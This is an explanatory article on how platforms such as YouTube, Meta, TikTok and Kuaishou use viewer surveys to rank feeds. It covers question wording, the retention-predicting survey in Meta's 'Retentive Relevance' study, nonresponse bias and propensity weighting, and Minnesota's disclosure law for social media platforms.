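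Evaluators can't watch everything, so YouTube trains models to imitate their decisions and applies them to all videos. It similarly extends star ratings from a few viewers to everyone, but a predicted star rating depends on who is watching, unlike the quality score these models produce. YouTube promotes news and information videos more when they have higher authoritativeness scores. It demotes borderline videos, and Goodrow wrote that the company's responsibility to society can take priority over clicks, watch time and surveys.

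Reputation is a useful clue to accuracy, but evaluators who rely on it favour established sources, and may score a careful video by an unknown person lower than a careless one by a famous broadcaster. For medical claims this bias is probably acceptable, because the alternative is to rely on viewers, who mostly know less than the evaluators.

After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Demotion should cause a large drop in this kind of viewing, but the drop doesn't measure how much borderline video people watched in total. By 2021, most views of borderline videos came from other sources, such as subscriptions.

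Demoting videos did not necessarily reduce watch time on YouTube. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months, according to an account by Goodrow that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the 2021 post, Goodrow put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. A short test would have been misleading, as with Facebook's removal of quality terms.

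### YouTube's description in 2026

YouTube still uses surveys, but its help pages now explain them in less detail. In January 2022, YouTube still said that only videos with four or five stars counted towards valued watch time. By March 2026, its help page for viewers listed "satisfaction surveys" among eight primary signals and explained only that viewers' ratings help the system gauge satisfaction as well as watch time. The page for creators, as of August, has nearly the same wording. Neither page mentions stars or valued watch time. YouTube may have replaced the measure or simply shortened the explanation.

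In February 2026, YouTube told creators that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". By August, YouTube was dividing the signals about a video's performance into appeal, engagement and satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues used a similar division in 2019, but YouTube now separates the choice to watch from how long people stay. YouTube does not publish the weight of each group, so creators can't tell how much a video's ratings would have to improve to make up for lower engagement in the ranking.

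YouTube's description of its evaluators has changed more. In 2022, YouTube wrote that it would not proactively recommend borderline videos unless the viewer subscribed to the channel. The creators' page from August 2026 still has a heading about reducing the spread of such videos, and it says that YouTube sets "a high bar" for the videos it displays prominently in recommendations. But it does not repeat the 2022 rule or mention evaluators deciding which videos are borderline. As of September, YouTube's *Recommendations* page says that evaluators help the company understand how "an average viewer might perceive the content". This differs from judging whether a video is accurate, since an average viewer may find a false video convincing.

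The evaluators' work may not have changed, despite the new wording. On the same page, YouTube still promises to elevate high-quality sources on news, personal finance, medicine and science. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, as of May 2026, outside evaluators still train with the public guidelines that Google uses for search results, and their feedback still helps train YouTube's systems.

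## Choosing the question

YouTube asks viewers how many stars they would give a video, while Facebook asked in 2020 whether a kind of post was good for the world. A model trained on star ratings may promote a post that a model trained on answers to Facebook's question would demote. A survey model's effect on a feed therefore depends largely on which question the company asks.

### Five subjects

Most documented questions are about the viewer's experience, the viewer's interests, the post, the world, or what the viewer will do next. A beekeeper, for example, might come across a forty-second video of a man setting fire to a wasps' nest in his garden, with a caption claiming that wasps are useless.

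| Subject | Typical question | The beekeeper's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her experience | Was this video worth your time? | Mostly. It was short and she watched it twice. |
| Her interests | To what extent does this video match your interests? | A lot. She follows dozens of accounts about insects. |
| The post | Is this high quality? | No. She knows the caption is false. |
| The world | Is this kind of post good for the world? | No. Somebody will copy him and burn down a shed. |
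| Her future behaviour | How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | Unlikely. One burning nest is enough. |

Her answers are all sincere and don't contradict one another. But a feed that relied on the first two would show her more videos like this, and one that relied on the other three would show her fewer.

The questions also differ in how far a company can trust or check the answers. The beekeeper is the best judge of whether she enjoyed the video, but she could be wrong about wasps, and could more easily be wrong about whether the video is good for the world. Her prediction of her own behaviour is the only answer the company can check against its records the next day, and those records don't show why she came back.

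Some questions fit under more than one heading. Cunningham and colleagues mention a Facebook survey about whether a post "leads to useful political discussions", which is partly about the post and partly about its effect on other people. Facebook has also asked whether users want to see more or fewer posts like the one on the screen. This is close to a question about interests, but it also works as a request to the ranking system. The same wording can be used in a survey about a post the platform picked or on a button that users press on posts they choose themselves.

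### Wording and scales

Several participants in the 2023 industry workshop had found that answers differ significantly depending on whether a survey asks if a post makes "you" angry or would make "people" angry. They had also found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

One reason to ask about "people" rather than "you" is that respondents don't like to admit some things about themselves. Survey researchers have long used this wording to get around that. But it also changes the question. A politician's supporter may feel no anger at a post attacking the politician's opponents and still be sure that it will enrage them. If a company wants to spare each user the posts that upset them personally, it needs to ask about "you". Asking about "people" is more useful for finding posts that start fights, because the answer depends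 less on who is responding.

Facebook asked whether "this kind of post" was good for the world, and even the word "kind" can affect the answer. Someone might consider one video of a burning wasp nest harmless but still think a feed full of them would be bad. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether "kind" means videos about wasps, videos of fires, or posts with false captions.

Answers on five-point scales tend to pile up at 4 and 5, which is why YouTube's 2018 scale had four grades of praise. One cause is the question itself. Several workshop participants said that "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers don't separate posts that were somewhat worth it from posts that were very much worth it. Another likely cause is that the ranking system has already picked posts it predicts the user will like.

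This is a problem for anyone training a model, because answers that hardly vary carry little information. The variance of a yes-or-no answer falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when half of all answers are favourable to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when 90% are. Adding more grades of praise spreads out the favourable answers. A company that wants to demote posts needs more than one negative option instead, so that it can tell dull posts from harmful ones.

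### Matching the company's own measures

Companies can test several wordings and keep the one they find most useful. They judge usefulness differently, and the public record describes two criteria.

The first is agreement with measures the company already has. The company shows several versions of a question to random samples of users and compares the answers with its existing scores for the same posts, such as a classifier's estimate that a post contains misinformation. It keeps the version whose answers agree best with those scores. The evidence that "good for the world" was chosen this way is Cunningham's account. There is more evidence for the general practice, as multiple platforms at the workshop reported trying out wordings to find questions that correlated with their quality or "integrity" measures.

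This search is necessary because the answers to most questions don't track quality. Cunningham believes that users' stated preferences rise with engagement, retention and how sensitive a post is (nudity, abuse, extreme partisanship), and are uncorrelated with objective quality. A company that ranked posts by answers to the first question it thought of might therefore show more of the posts it wanted to demote.

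If the company already has a misinformation score, it could demote posts with bad scores. Cunningham notes a similar oddity. Platforms demote posts with certain sharing patterns because those patterns correlate with, say, hate speech, although it would seem more efficient to use the patterns as inputs to a hate speech classifier and demote the posts it flags. He attributes this partly to companies not wanting to be seen judging content, which is also a reason to prefer a survey question.

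### Predicting who comes back

The second criterion is how well the answers predict whether users will return. At the time of the workshop, multiple platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the question's wording and on how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

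In *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues started from the outcome they wanted to predict and wrote a question to match it. They asked users how likely or unlikely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this." They based the question on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which people's intentions strongly predict what they do.

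The researchers first tested the question on eight people in the United States, who thought aloud for about half an hour each while answering. They asked what the question meant to each person, which video they had in mind, how they decided on a rating and whether the options were easy to use. The paper reports that seven of the eight (87.5%) reliably told the question apart from two others. Eight is a normal number for this kind of interview, but all eight were in the United States, and the survey itself ran in 18 countries.

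Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta collected 63,708 answers to the new question. It separately collected 76,263 answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and 58,872 to the question about interests. Each survey appeared over the feed right after a video, with a playable thumbnail so people could check what they were rating. Meta chose the moments at random, including after videos that users had skipped. Including skipped videos is important because users would often rate them badly, and surveys that cover only videos people chose to watch leave them out.

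The answers to the three questions overlapped. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, the new measure had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with matching interests. For videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, it correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69, against 0.55 for interests). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65, against 0.51 for "worth your time"). People seem to come back to some subjects because they found the last video worthwhile, and to others because they like the subject.

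The preprint of *Retentive Relevance* (2025) gives its two overall correlations as 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.71–0.75, and 0.58, with an interval of 0.66–0.70. These figures can't be right, because an interval of this kind contains its estimate. The conference version keeps the correlations and corrects the intervals to 0.61–0.65 and 0.56–0.60.

The main test was whether an answer helped predict whether the user would return the next day. A user had to watch more than a minimal number of videos to count as returning, which ruled out opening the app by accident. The researchers trained a model on 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the user's reactions to the video, the video's subject and the user's demographics. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time and compared the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random user who returned above a random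 user who did not.

| Information in the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little past activity |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With "return for more posts like this" | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With "match your interests" | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the new question made a statistically significant difference in predicting which users would return. Given 100 pairs of users, one who returned and one who did not, the model without survey answers ranked the returning user higher in about 83 pairs. Adding answers to the new question raised this to about 86. The gain was larger for people with little past activity, about whom Meta otherwise knows least. For them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

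How can "worth your time" correlate at 0.63 with the best predictor and add nothing itself? A formula in Cunningham's appendix suggests one answer. He derives it for engagement and quality, but it works for any two signals on a standard scale. If *e* is the correlation of predicted engagement with retention, *s* that of the survey answer with retention, and *c* the correlation between the two signals, the best weight for the survey answer is:

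weight = (s − c × e) / (1 − c²)

In an invented example, *e* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.24. If the survey answers follow engagement closely, with *c* at 0.8, the weight is zero, because the answers predict retention but add nothing to what the company can already predict from engagement. If *c* is 0.2, the weight is about 0.19. The first case would fit Cunningham's experience that answers to questions such as "worth your time" are highly correlated with engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues report that their question shared little information with any single engagement signal.

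The answer scales could be another reason. The new question's options ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with a neutral option in the middle, while those for "worth your time" ran from "not at all" to "completely", with no neutral option. If most people chose the top options, the answers may have varied too little to predict much. Meta would have had to try both questions with the same kind of scale to find out.

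A bigger doubt is what the new question measures. Someone who opens the app every evening may answer "very likely" after almost any video. Her answer helps predict whether she will return tomorrow, but it doesn't help Meta choose which video to show her. The model's 28 days of past activity should account for much of this habit, but people also know things that the records don't contain, such as that they are about to go on holiday or are fed up with the app. The gain in AUC could come from such knowledge, from the effect of the video, or from both. Meta's 14-day test, in which the predictions changed a real feed, is a better guide.

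The study also provides little evidence about the long term, despite the subtitle "Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems". The preprint described the question as "capturing longer term user intentions". The researchers say in the conference version that their results concern next-day returns and a two-week experiment, and do not by themselves establish effects on longer-run value.

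A single question can sometimes meet both criteria. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that Facebook had recently started asking people whether they would like to see more posts like the one shown, and that the answers had apparently helped raise both retention and many objective measures of quality.

### Does the choice decide the result?

If a company keeps only the question whose answers match its own scores, users may appear to have chosen something the company had already decided. Cunningham and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a platform could experiment with wording to find an "innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

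Suppose a company tests ten wordings of a survey question. Users rate misinformation as highly as other posts under nine wordings and lower under the tenth, which the company keeps. It then demotes misinformation and explains that users called these posts bad for the world, which is true but leaves out their answers to the other nine wordings.

Defenders can reply that researchers validate any new measure this way. Psychologists writing a depression questionnaire compare the answers with clinicians' diagnoses and drop the items that don't match, and this is accepted practice. It would be strange to demote posts based on a question whose answers had no relation to any other sign of quality. Cunningham and colleagues add that surveys can make demotions more legitimate, because users indicate which content they consider low quality.

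The choice of wording also doesn't determine the answer for every post. If users' answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the company's misinformation score, the two share only a quarter of their variation (0.5² = 0.25), so users can still disagree with the company about many posts. They can also tell the company things it didn't want to hear, as Facebook's users did about its most widely seen posts.

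The comparison with a depression questionnaire fails in one respect. Psychologists first decide what they want to measure, and every item is an attempt to measure it. "Worth your time" and "good for the world" measure different things, so the beekeeper could sincerely answer yes to one and no to the other. A company that drops "worth your time" because the answers don't match its misinformation score is changing what it measures rather than removing a faulty question.

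So the company can honestly say that many users think these posts do harm, but not that users would rather not see them, since it may have rejected the questions on which they said the reverse. It also can't use the answers as independent evidence that its misinformation score is right if it picked the question for agreeing with that score. Cunningham and colleagues list "proving that pre-existing quality measures are correct" among the uses of surveys, but this only works for a measure that wasn't used to choose the question. In 2019, for example, Facebook asked people whether comments were of high or low quality. Higher ratings correlated with less bullying and incivility and a higher likelihood of "love" reactions. These correlations are useful evidence for the question, provided Facebook did not choose its wording to produce them.

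Choosing a question because it predicts retention has a similar problem, except that the company's commercial goal takes the place of its misinformation score. Bakhshi and colleagues call their approach "user-centered" and argue that it brings systems closer to users' "stated interests and values". But their question asks what people expect to do, which can differ from what they want. Someone trying to watch fewer videos of street fights may truthfully answer that he is very likely to come back for more. The "worth your time" question at least lets him say he regrets watching, but it was of no use for predicting next-day retention.

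Companies could address much of the objection by publishing the wordings they tried and how people answered each one. Readers could then see whether users disliked a kind of post under most wordings or only one.

### What companies disclose, and what Minnesota asks for

Bakhshi and colleagues print the full wording and answer options of their three questions, which is unusual, although they call the app only "a large social media platform". Meta's public pages are less specific. On an undated page about Facebook's feed, Meta says it uses "worth your time" surveys to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. The page mentions over 100 prediction models, including one for whether a user will find a news article informative, but gives no weights for these predictions and no reasons for choosing the questions. Meta's June 2026 page about the same feed lists no predicted survey answers.

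A Minnesota law passed in 2024 would require more. Minnesota Statutes' *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) obliges platforms to explain publicly how they assess content quality and users' "expressed preferences", and how they use both in ranking, including how much weight these assessments get relative to other signals. The law doesn't mention surveys. A company that judged quality from survey answers would have to disclose this, but it could probably comply without publishing the questions it asked or the ones it rejected.

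Minnesota Statutes' *325M.31 Definitions* describes an expressed preference as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what a user wants, and rules out inferring one from time spent, comments or reshares. A survey answer about what someone wants to see could easily meet this definition, but a predicted answer for someone who was never asked probably would not, especially if the model relies on how long that person watched similar videos. The company might still have to describe the prediction as an assessment of quality.

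The law also covers experiments on 1,000 or more users in Minnesota. For each experiment, the platform must describe the conditions and report how they affected the viewing of posts that "users indicate to be high or low quality". If this rule had applied in 2020, Facebook might have had to publish the missing figures from its two "bad for the world" experiments. That would depend on whether enough Minnesotans took part and whether "bad for the world" counts as low quality.

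The law took effect on July 1, 2025, but the largest companies have not had to comply. NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued the day before, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. NetChoice compares ranking algorithms to a newspaper's editorial decisions. MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law* reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the court rules on the group's request for an injunction. Both sides had until January 23, 2026 to file their arguments. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) lists coverage through the end of April 2026, which includes no ruling on the request.

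Minnesota's legislature kept the disclosure duties when it amended the section in 2026. The amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, only added a requirement, starting in July 2027, that platforms explain how they estimate users' ages.

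## Who answers, and how platforms correct for those who do not

Most users never see the survey question, and most who see it ignore it. A survey model learns from the few who answer, so its predictions for everyone else can be inaccurate if those few differ from other users.

### From a million views to a hundred answers

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, puts its one-question satisfaction survey at the bottom of the screen, where users can answer with one tap while the video keeps playing. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, the survey appears on about 0.5% of video views. Users click on fewer than 2% of these surveys, so a million views yield about 5,000 surveys and fewer than 100 answers.

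Response rates are about as low elsewhere. They were roughly 2% for satisfaction surveys at Google (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020) and about 0.6% for a survey inside LinkedIn's mobile app (Duan, Weng and colleagues, *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, 2019). POPROX, an academic platform that emails personalised news to volunteers, also got very few replies to its short weekly survey. Its builders found little published advice on the problem, because companies keep much of their research on survey participation to themselves (Higley, Burke and colleagues, *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025).

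Companies could survey users more often, but surveys interrupt them. LinkedIn found that showing a survey caused a short-term drop in its business metrics, which went away if the company waited long enough before asking the same person again. Waiting periods can distort the sample, though. Heavy users visit more often, so a random draw tends to pick them early. The waiting period then excludes them, and later draws contain too many light users. To avoid this, LinkedIn divided all its members into fixed random groups and surveyed one group at a time.

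The people who answer surveys are not typical users. LinkedIn members who were actively looking for a job were six times as likely to respond as other members (0.96% versus 0.16%), and they scored the product 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. Christakopoulou and colleagues report that response rates at Google rose with satisfaction, but they don't explain how they sorted unanswered surveys, which have no score, by satisfaction.

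They also write that people tend to respond only when they feel strongly, which would bring in angry users as well as happy ones. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) describes the same pattern in software feedback buttons, which satisfied and dissatisfied users both click more often than neutral users do.

### Exposure, silence and carelessness

Survey answers can mislead in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

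The platform chooses which posts people see, so it collects no answers about the posts it never shows them. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) calls this exposure bias. The usual correction gives more weight to reactions to posts that had little chance of appearing, but it cannot correct for posts that had no chance of appearing.

The rules for triggering a survey can narrow the selection further. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so that the answer reflects a real viewing. But this leaves out the videos that people swipe away immediately, which are probably the ones they like least. Google's survey asked about items that users had recently consumed, which probably has a similar effect. Meta's surveys avoid the problem by including skipped videos.

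Nonresponse bias arises after the platform has asked. Duan and colleagues give a formula for it:

true average − average of the answers = (1 − response rate) × (average among those who stay silent − average among those who answer)

At a response rate of 2%, the average rating is off by 98% of the difference between users who answer and users who don't. If those who don't answer would have given half a star less, the average is 0.49 stars too high. Sending ten times as many surveys doesn't reduce this error, because the response rate stays the same.

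Finally, some people answer without thinking. This matters most for rare judgments. Suppose 1% of videos are inappropriate and 5% of respondents tap "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will record about 3.5% of videos as inappropriate, and roughly seven in ten of those "yes" answers will come from random taps. The same random tapping would lower a satisfaction rate of 80% only to 78.5%.

Platforms have partial remedies for unreliable answers. Kuaishou offers "Uncertain" as an answer so that people don't have to guess. Meta varies the order of the options, so people who always tap the first one don't all skew the result in the same direction. In a COVID-19 survey that Facebook ran, some people used the box for describing their gender to make discriminatory statements, and their other answers also looked suspicious. *Time trends, factors associated with, and reasons for COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*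 excluded them from the main analysis and got largely similar results when it included them. Hostile respondents who leave no such trace are harder to find. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on TikTok's surveys, acknowledges that users may answer at random and leaves the problem to future work.

### Counting some answers more than others

Most published corrections deal with nonresponse. The standard one is inverse propensity weighting, where the "propensity" is the probability that a given person will answer a given survey. If that probability is *p*, the platform counts their answer 1/*p* times. Everyone who gets a survey then counts *p* × 1/*p* = 1 time on average, so people who rarely answer have the same average influence as people who often do.

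In an invented example, a company shows 1,000 surveys, half to frequent users and half to occasional ones:

| | Surveys shown | Answers | Favourable | Response rate | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 500 | 100 | 80 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 400 |
| Occasional users | 500 | 20 | 8 | 4% | 25 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 88 | 12% | | 1,000 | 600 |

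The raw favourable rate is 88/120, or 73%, while the weighted rate is 600/1,000, or 60%. The raw rate is higher because frequent users, who answer more favourably, supplied five out of six answers but received half of the surveys.

When the company trains a survey model, it multiplies the model's error on each answer by that answer's weight. A mistake about an occasional user then counts five times as much as one about a frequent user, so the model fits occasional users better than it would without the weights.

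The disadvantage is that a few people can swing the result. If one occasional user changes their answer, the estimate moves by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a frequent user. Companies therefore often cap the weights. With a cap of 15 in this example, the estimate would be 520/800, or 65%, which would be more stable but still partly biased.

The weights are also only as accurate as the estimated probabilities. Here two response rates are enough, but real platforms have to estimate a probability for each user and post. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting these probabilities appropriately as a major unsolved challenge.

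### Predicting who will answer

Christakopoulou and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use this method to correct for response rates in satisfaction surveys. They built one neural network with two outputs. The first predicts how satisfied a user will be with an item and is trained on answered surveys. The second predicts whether the user will answer the survey and is trained on all surveys shown, including ignored ones. Both use the same information about the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day.

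Because 98% of surveys went unanswered, the second output had few responses to learn from. The researchers got better results by discarding most of the unanswered surveys, so that responses made up half of the training data, and then scaling the predicted probabilities back to the real rate. They also capped the weights at both ends. Everyone in the quarter least likely to respond got the same weight as a person at the edge of that quarter. The cap keeps the model stable but weakens the correction for people in that quarter.

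On stored data, the weighted model made smaller errors for people who were unlikely to respond, without making larger errors for others. In a live test, unsatisfying experiences fell overall. They fell most in the groups with the lowest response rates but rose slightly in the group with the highest. The researchers formed these groups from random sets of browser cookies, so the groups' response rates probably differed partly by chance. They don't define the measure of unsatisfying experience. If it came from surveys, it had the same nonresponse problem as the training data.

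TikTok's version is a separate "survey-submit" model that estimates the chance that a user will submit an answer after watching a particular video. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. TikTok uses the estimates to weight the answers that train its survey model. Yu and colleagues compared the weighted survey model with an unweighted one. The table gives the AUC of each for all answers and for the quarter of answers with the lowest estimated chance of being submitted.

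| Survey | All answers: unweighted | All answers: weighted | Least likely to answer: unweighted | Least likely to answer: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.71 | 0.855 |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.75 | 0.867 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.672 | 0.697 |

The increase from 0.71 to 0.855 is large, but the paper doesn't report how many answers it is based on. If there were only a few dozen, much of the increase could be due to chance. Once TikTok had improved its prediction network in other ways, weighting raised the AUC for the satisfaction survey only from 0.7720 to 0.7722.

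All of these figures come from people who answered surveys, including those "least likely to answer", so they can't show how well the model predicts the opinions of people who didn't answer. Another TikTok test offers some evidence about them, though it is indirect because it uses likes, shares and saves instead of survey answers. TikTok records these actions for everybody, and the test checks whether the model ranks the videos a user liked, shared or saved above the others that user saw. Adding weights to the improved network raised the score on this test from 0.7123 to 0.7173.

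The paper also contains a mistake in its formula for the share of users who like a video:

P(like) = P(like, given an answer) × P(answer)

This is the probability that a survey comes back with the answer "I like it". As a measure of how many users like the video, it counts everyone who stayed silent as not liking it. In the example above, it would give 73.3% × 12% = 8.8%. The correct relation has a second term:

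P(like) = P(like, given an answer) × P(answer) + P(like, given silence) × P(silence)

TikTok's weights don't depend on the faulty formula, so the mistake does not invalidate its results. But every correction requires a guess about the missing term, which is how many of the users who don't answer the survey like the video.

For its "return for more posts like this" survey, Meta used a variant called covariate balancing. This method chooses the probabilities of answering so that the weighted respondents resemble the whole group on recorded features, rather than only predicting who will answer. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, time on the platform and activity, and trimmed extreme values. They then checked that the weighted respondents differed from the whole group by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every feature. In the example, frequent users make up 83% of the raw answers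 and 50% of the weighted ones, so the weighted sample would pass. Standard survey-weighting software, such as the Python package *balance* (2023), also offers the method.

Meta also weights the answers to its Reels survey, and writes that the resulting dataset "accurately reflects real user preferences". In the same post, it lists "reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery" among the work still to do.

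### What anger does to the weights

All these methods assume that, among people with the same recorded features, whether someone answers does not depend on what they would say. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Duan and colleagues assume that "members who share similar characteristics would respond similarly", whether or not they answered.

This assumption can fail when angry users are more likely to answer. In the example, suppose that 400 of the 500 occasional users would answer favourably and the other 100 are furious about what they saw. If 2% of the first group and 12% of the second answer, the company receives 8 favourable answers and 12 unfavourable ones, exactly as before. It weights each answer by 25 and concludes that 40% of occasional users are favourable, when the true figure is 80%.

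If frequent users answer regardless of their mood, the true rate for all 1,000 surveys is also 80%. The raw estimate was 73% and the weighted one is 60%, so weighting has increased the error from 7 percentage points to 20. Meta's balance check would not reveal this error, because the weighted sample still has the right proportions of frequent and occasional users. To correct the estimate, the company would have to give favourable occasional users a weight of 50 and furious ones a weight of about 8, which requires knowing how the users who did not answer feel.

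More features help correct for nonresponse if they reflect some of the viewers' anger. Google's and TikTok's models include information about the item, so they can account for higher response rates on videos of street fights, but not for angry viewers being more likely to respond than similar viewers of the same fight. This could matter a great deal for a question like "is this good for the world?", which invites people to object.

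LinkedIn tried different pairs of features and kept the pair that changed the result most, job-seeking status and activity. Weighting by these lowered the product's score by 6.5 points in the United States and 10.9 in Germany. Changes this large show that the raw scores were misleading, but they do not show that the weighted scores are right. Duan and colleagues say they do not know how much bias is left.

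### A survey with a known answer

Companies usually can't check survey results against the true figures, but official counts existed for COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook invited random samples of its adult users to take a survey, used profile information to weight their answers by inverse propensity, and then adjusted the results to match the population by age and gender. About 250,000 Americans took part each week. By the end of May 2021, the survey estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated, while the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021).

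The results for India were worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found an average error of 37 percentage points in Facebook's survey, despite about 25,000 answers a week. A telephone survey about a tenth of the size was off by 14 points. Even after weighting, which did not use education, 74% of the Indian respondents to Facebook's survey had been to college, compared with 13% of adults.

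This test mixes nonresponse with the exclusion of people who don't use Facebook, whom a survey model for a feed doesn't have to represent. Only 40% of Indian adults actively used Facebook, compared with 87% of adults in the United States, so the 17-point error in the United States is more relevant. It suggests that large errors can remain after careful weighting.

The same survey measured changes in the share of Americans vaccinated much more accurately than the share itself, because a bias that stays constant cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. Its estimates of the share were typically about as accurate as a random sample of 15 people, while its estimates of the change from one period to the next were about as accurate as random samples of 10,000.

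This is encouraging for ranking, since a value formula only compares posts, and their order doesn't change if every predicted answer is too low by the same amount. But posts differ in how much anger they provoke, so the bias will differ between them too. Experiments have a similar weakness. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that a comparison of survey answers can be biased even if the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version, because the new version may change who responds. For example, people who hate a redesign may be especially keen to say so.

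### Asking the people who stayed silent

Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the ideal test as an intervention that forces everyone to answer. No platform can do that, but it could come closer by contacting a random sample of people who ignored the survey and working hard to get their answers. In the example, 480 occasional users did not answer. About 40% of them are favourable if the weights are right, and about 82% if anger drove the responses. A hundred replies would be enough to distinguish these cases, provided that nearly everyone contacted replied. Neither Google's nor TikTok's paper reports such a follow-up.

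A cheaper test is to vary the response rate. The company could offer a random group of users a small reward for answering, or show them the question more prominently, and compare their weighted answers with everyone else's. If the response rate rises from 4% to 20% and the weighted result moves from 40% to 60% favourable, the original weights were probably wrong. If the result stays the same, that is some evidence for the assumption, though the people who still don't answer may differ from those who do. Rewards can also attract people who tap anything to collect them, so a changed result could reflect careless answers instead. Showing the question more prominently avoids that problem but probably persuades fewer people to answer than a reward would.

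## Predicting the answers nobody gave

At Kuaishou, fewer than one view in 10,000 produces a survey answer, and weighting those answers does not supply the missing ones. A survey model predicts the missing answers by learning which users and posts go with favourable ones. Its accuracy depends largely on how much the platform's records reveal about people's tastes.

### From a five-point scale to a probability

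Companies usually start by reducing each answer to yes or no. Meta does this for its question about interests because a yes-or-no model is simpler to build and the detailed answers are noisy. Someone's choice between "a lot" and "a great deal" may depend more on how they use rating scales than on the video.

For the question about returning for more posts, Bakhshi and colleagues count "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two "unlikely" options as no. They discard neutral answers because including them lowered the model's AUC by 2.3%. The model is therefore trained to predict the share of yes answers among users who weren't neutral, rather than among all users. Suppose one video would get 30% yes, 50% neutral and 20% no answers, and another would get 60% yes and 40% no. The model should give both videos a score of 60%, although the second would get twice as many yes answers and twice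 as many no answers.

TikTok keeps its neutral answers but counts them as favourable. Its satisfaction survey offers "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it", and Yu and colleagues train the model to distinguish "I don't like it" from the other two. The model can therefore predict which videos people will dislike, but not whether they will like the rest or feel neutral about them.

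The engineers then choose the model's inputs, called features. Some describe the user, such as their language, and others describe the post, such as its topic or how many people have reported it. TikTok's model also has an embedding for every user, video and author, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts until similar users, or similar videos, have similar lists. Embeddings let the model predict answers for people who have never answered a survey, because their lists resemble those of people who have. When Yu and colleagues set features to zero and measured how far the AUC fell, they found that language, region and device mattered most.

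Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty based on its predicted probabilities and users' actual answers. In Bakhshi and colleagues' model, the penalty is −log(p) if the user said yes and −log(1 − p) if the user said no, where p is the predicted probability of a yes. A prediction of 80% gives a penalty of 0.22 if the user said yes and 1.61 if the user said no, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

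Finally, the engineers measure the model's AUC on held-back answers. TikTok also checks whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, by dividing the average prediction by the actual rate and subtracting 1. Its original model predicted 6% too many dislikes and 15% too many complaints about sexual content. An inflated prediction acts like a larger weight in the value formula.

### One viewer's answer or everyone's average

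A model whose inputs include information about the viewer predicts whether that particular user would say yes about a post. A quality score instead estimates how users in general would answer.

A platform needs to predict each user's own answer to "was this video worth your time?", because an average of different people's answers is no use to any of them.

The answer to "Is this good for the world?" isn't supposed to depend on who sees the post. If two people disagree, either one of them is mistaken or they want different things for the world. A feed that ranked posts by each user's own predicted answer would hide a post from people who object to it and keep showing it to people who approve, much as predicted star ratings tend to steer flat-earth videos towards the people most likely to believe them.

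A quality score therefore suits the question better. Cunningham and colleagues say that the "good for the world" and "bad for the world" figures in Facebook's analysis of high-reach posts are averages of users' answers. Facebook has not disclosed whether its demotion model worked the same way.

The company still has to decide whose answers to average. Suppose a conspiracy group's post reaches 900 followers and 100 other people, and 10% of the followers and 80% of the others would call it bad for the world. Overall, 17% of viewers would call it bad. If followers make up 1% of the platform's users, about 79% of all users would. Surveys of people who have seen a post measure the first figure, so a post can look harmless because the ranking system showed it mostly to people who approve of it. To estimate the second figure, the company could predict how each person in a random sample of all its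 users would answer, including those who would never see the post, and average the predictions.

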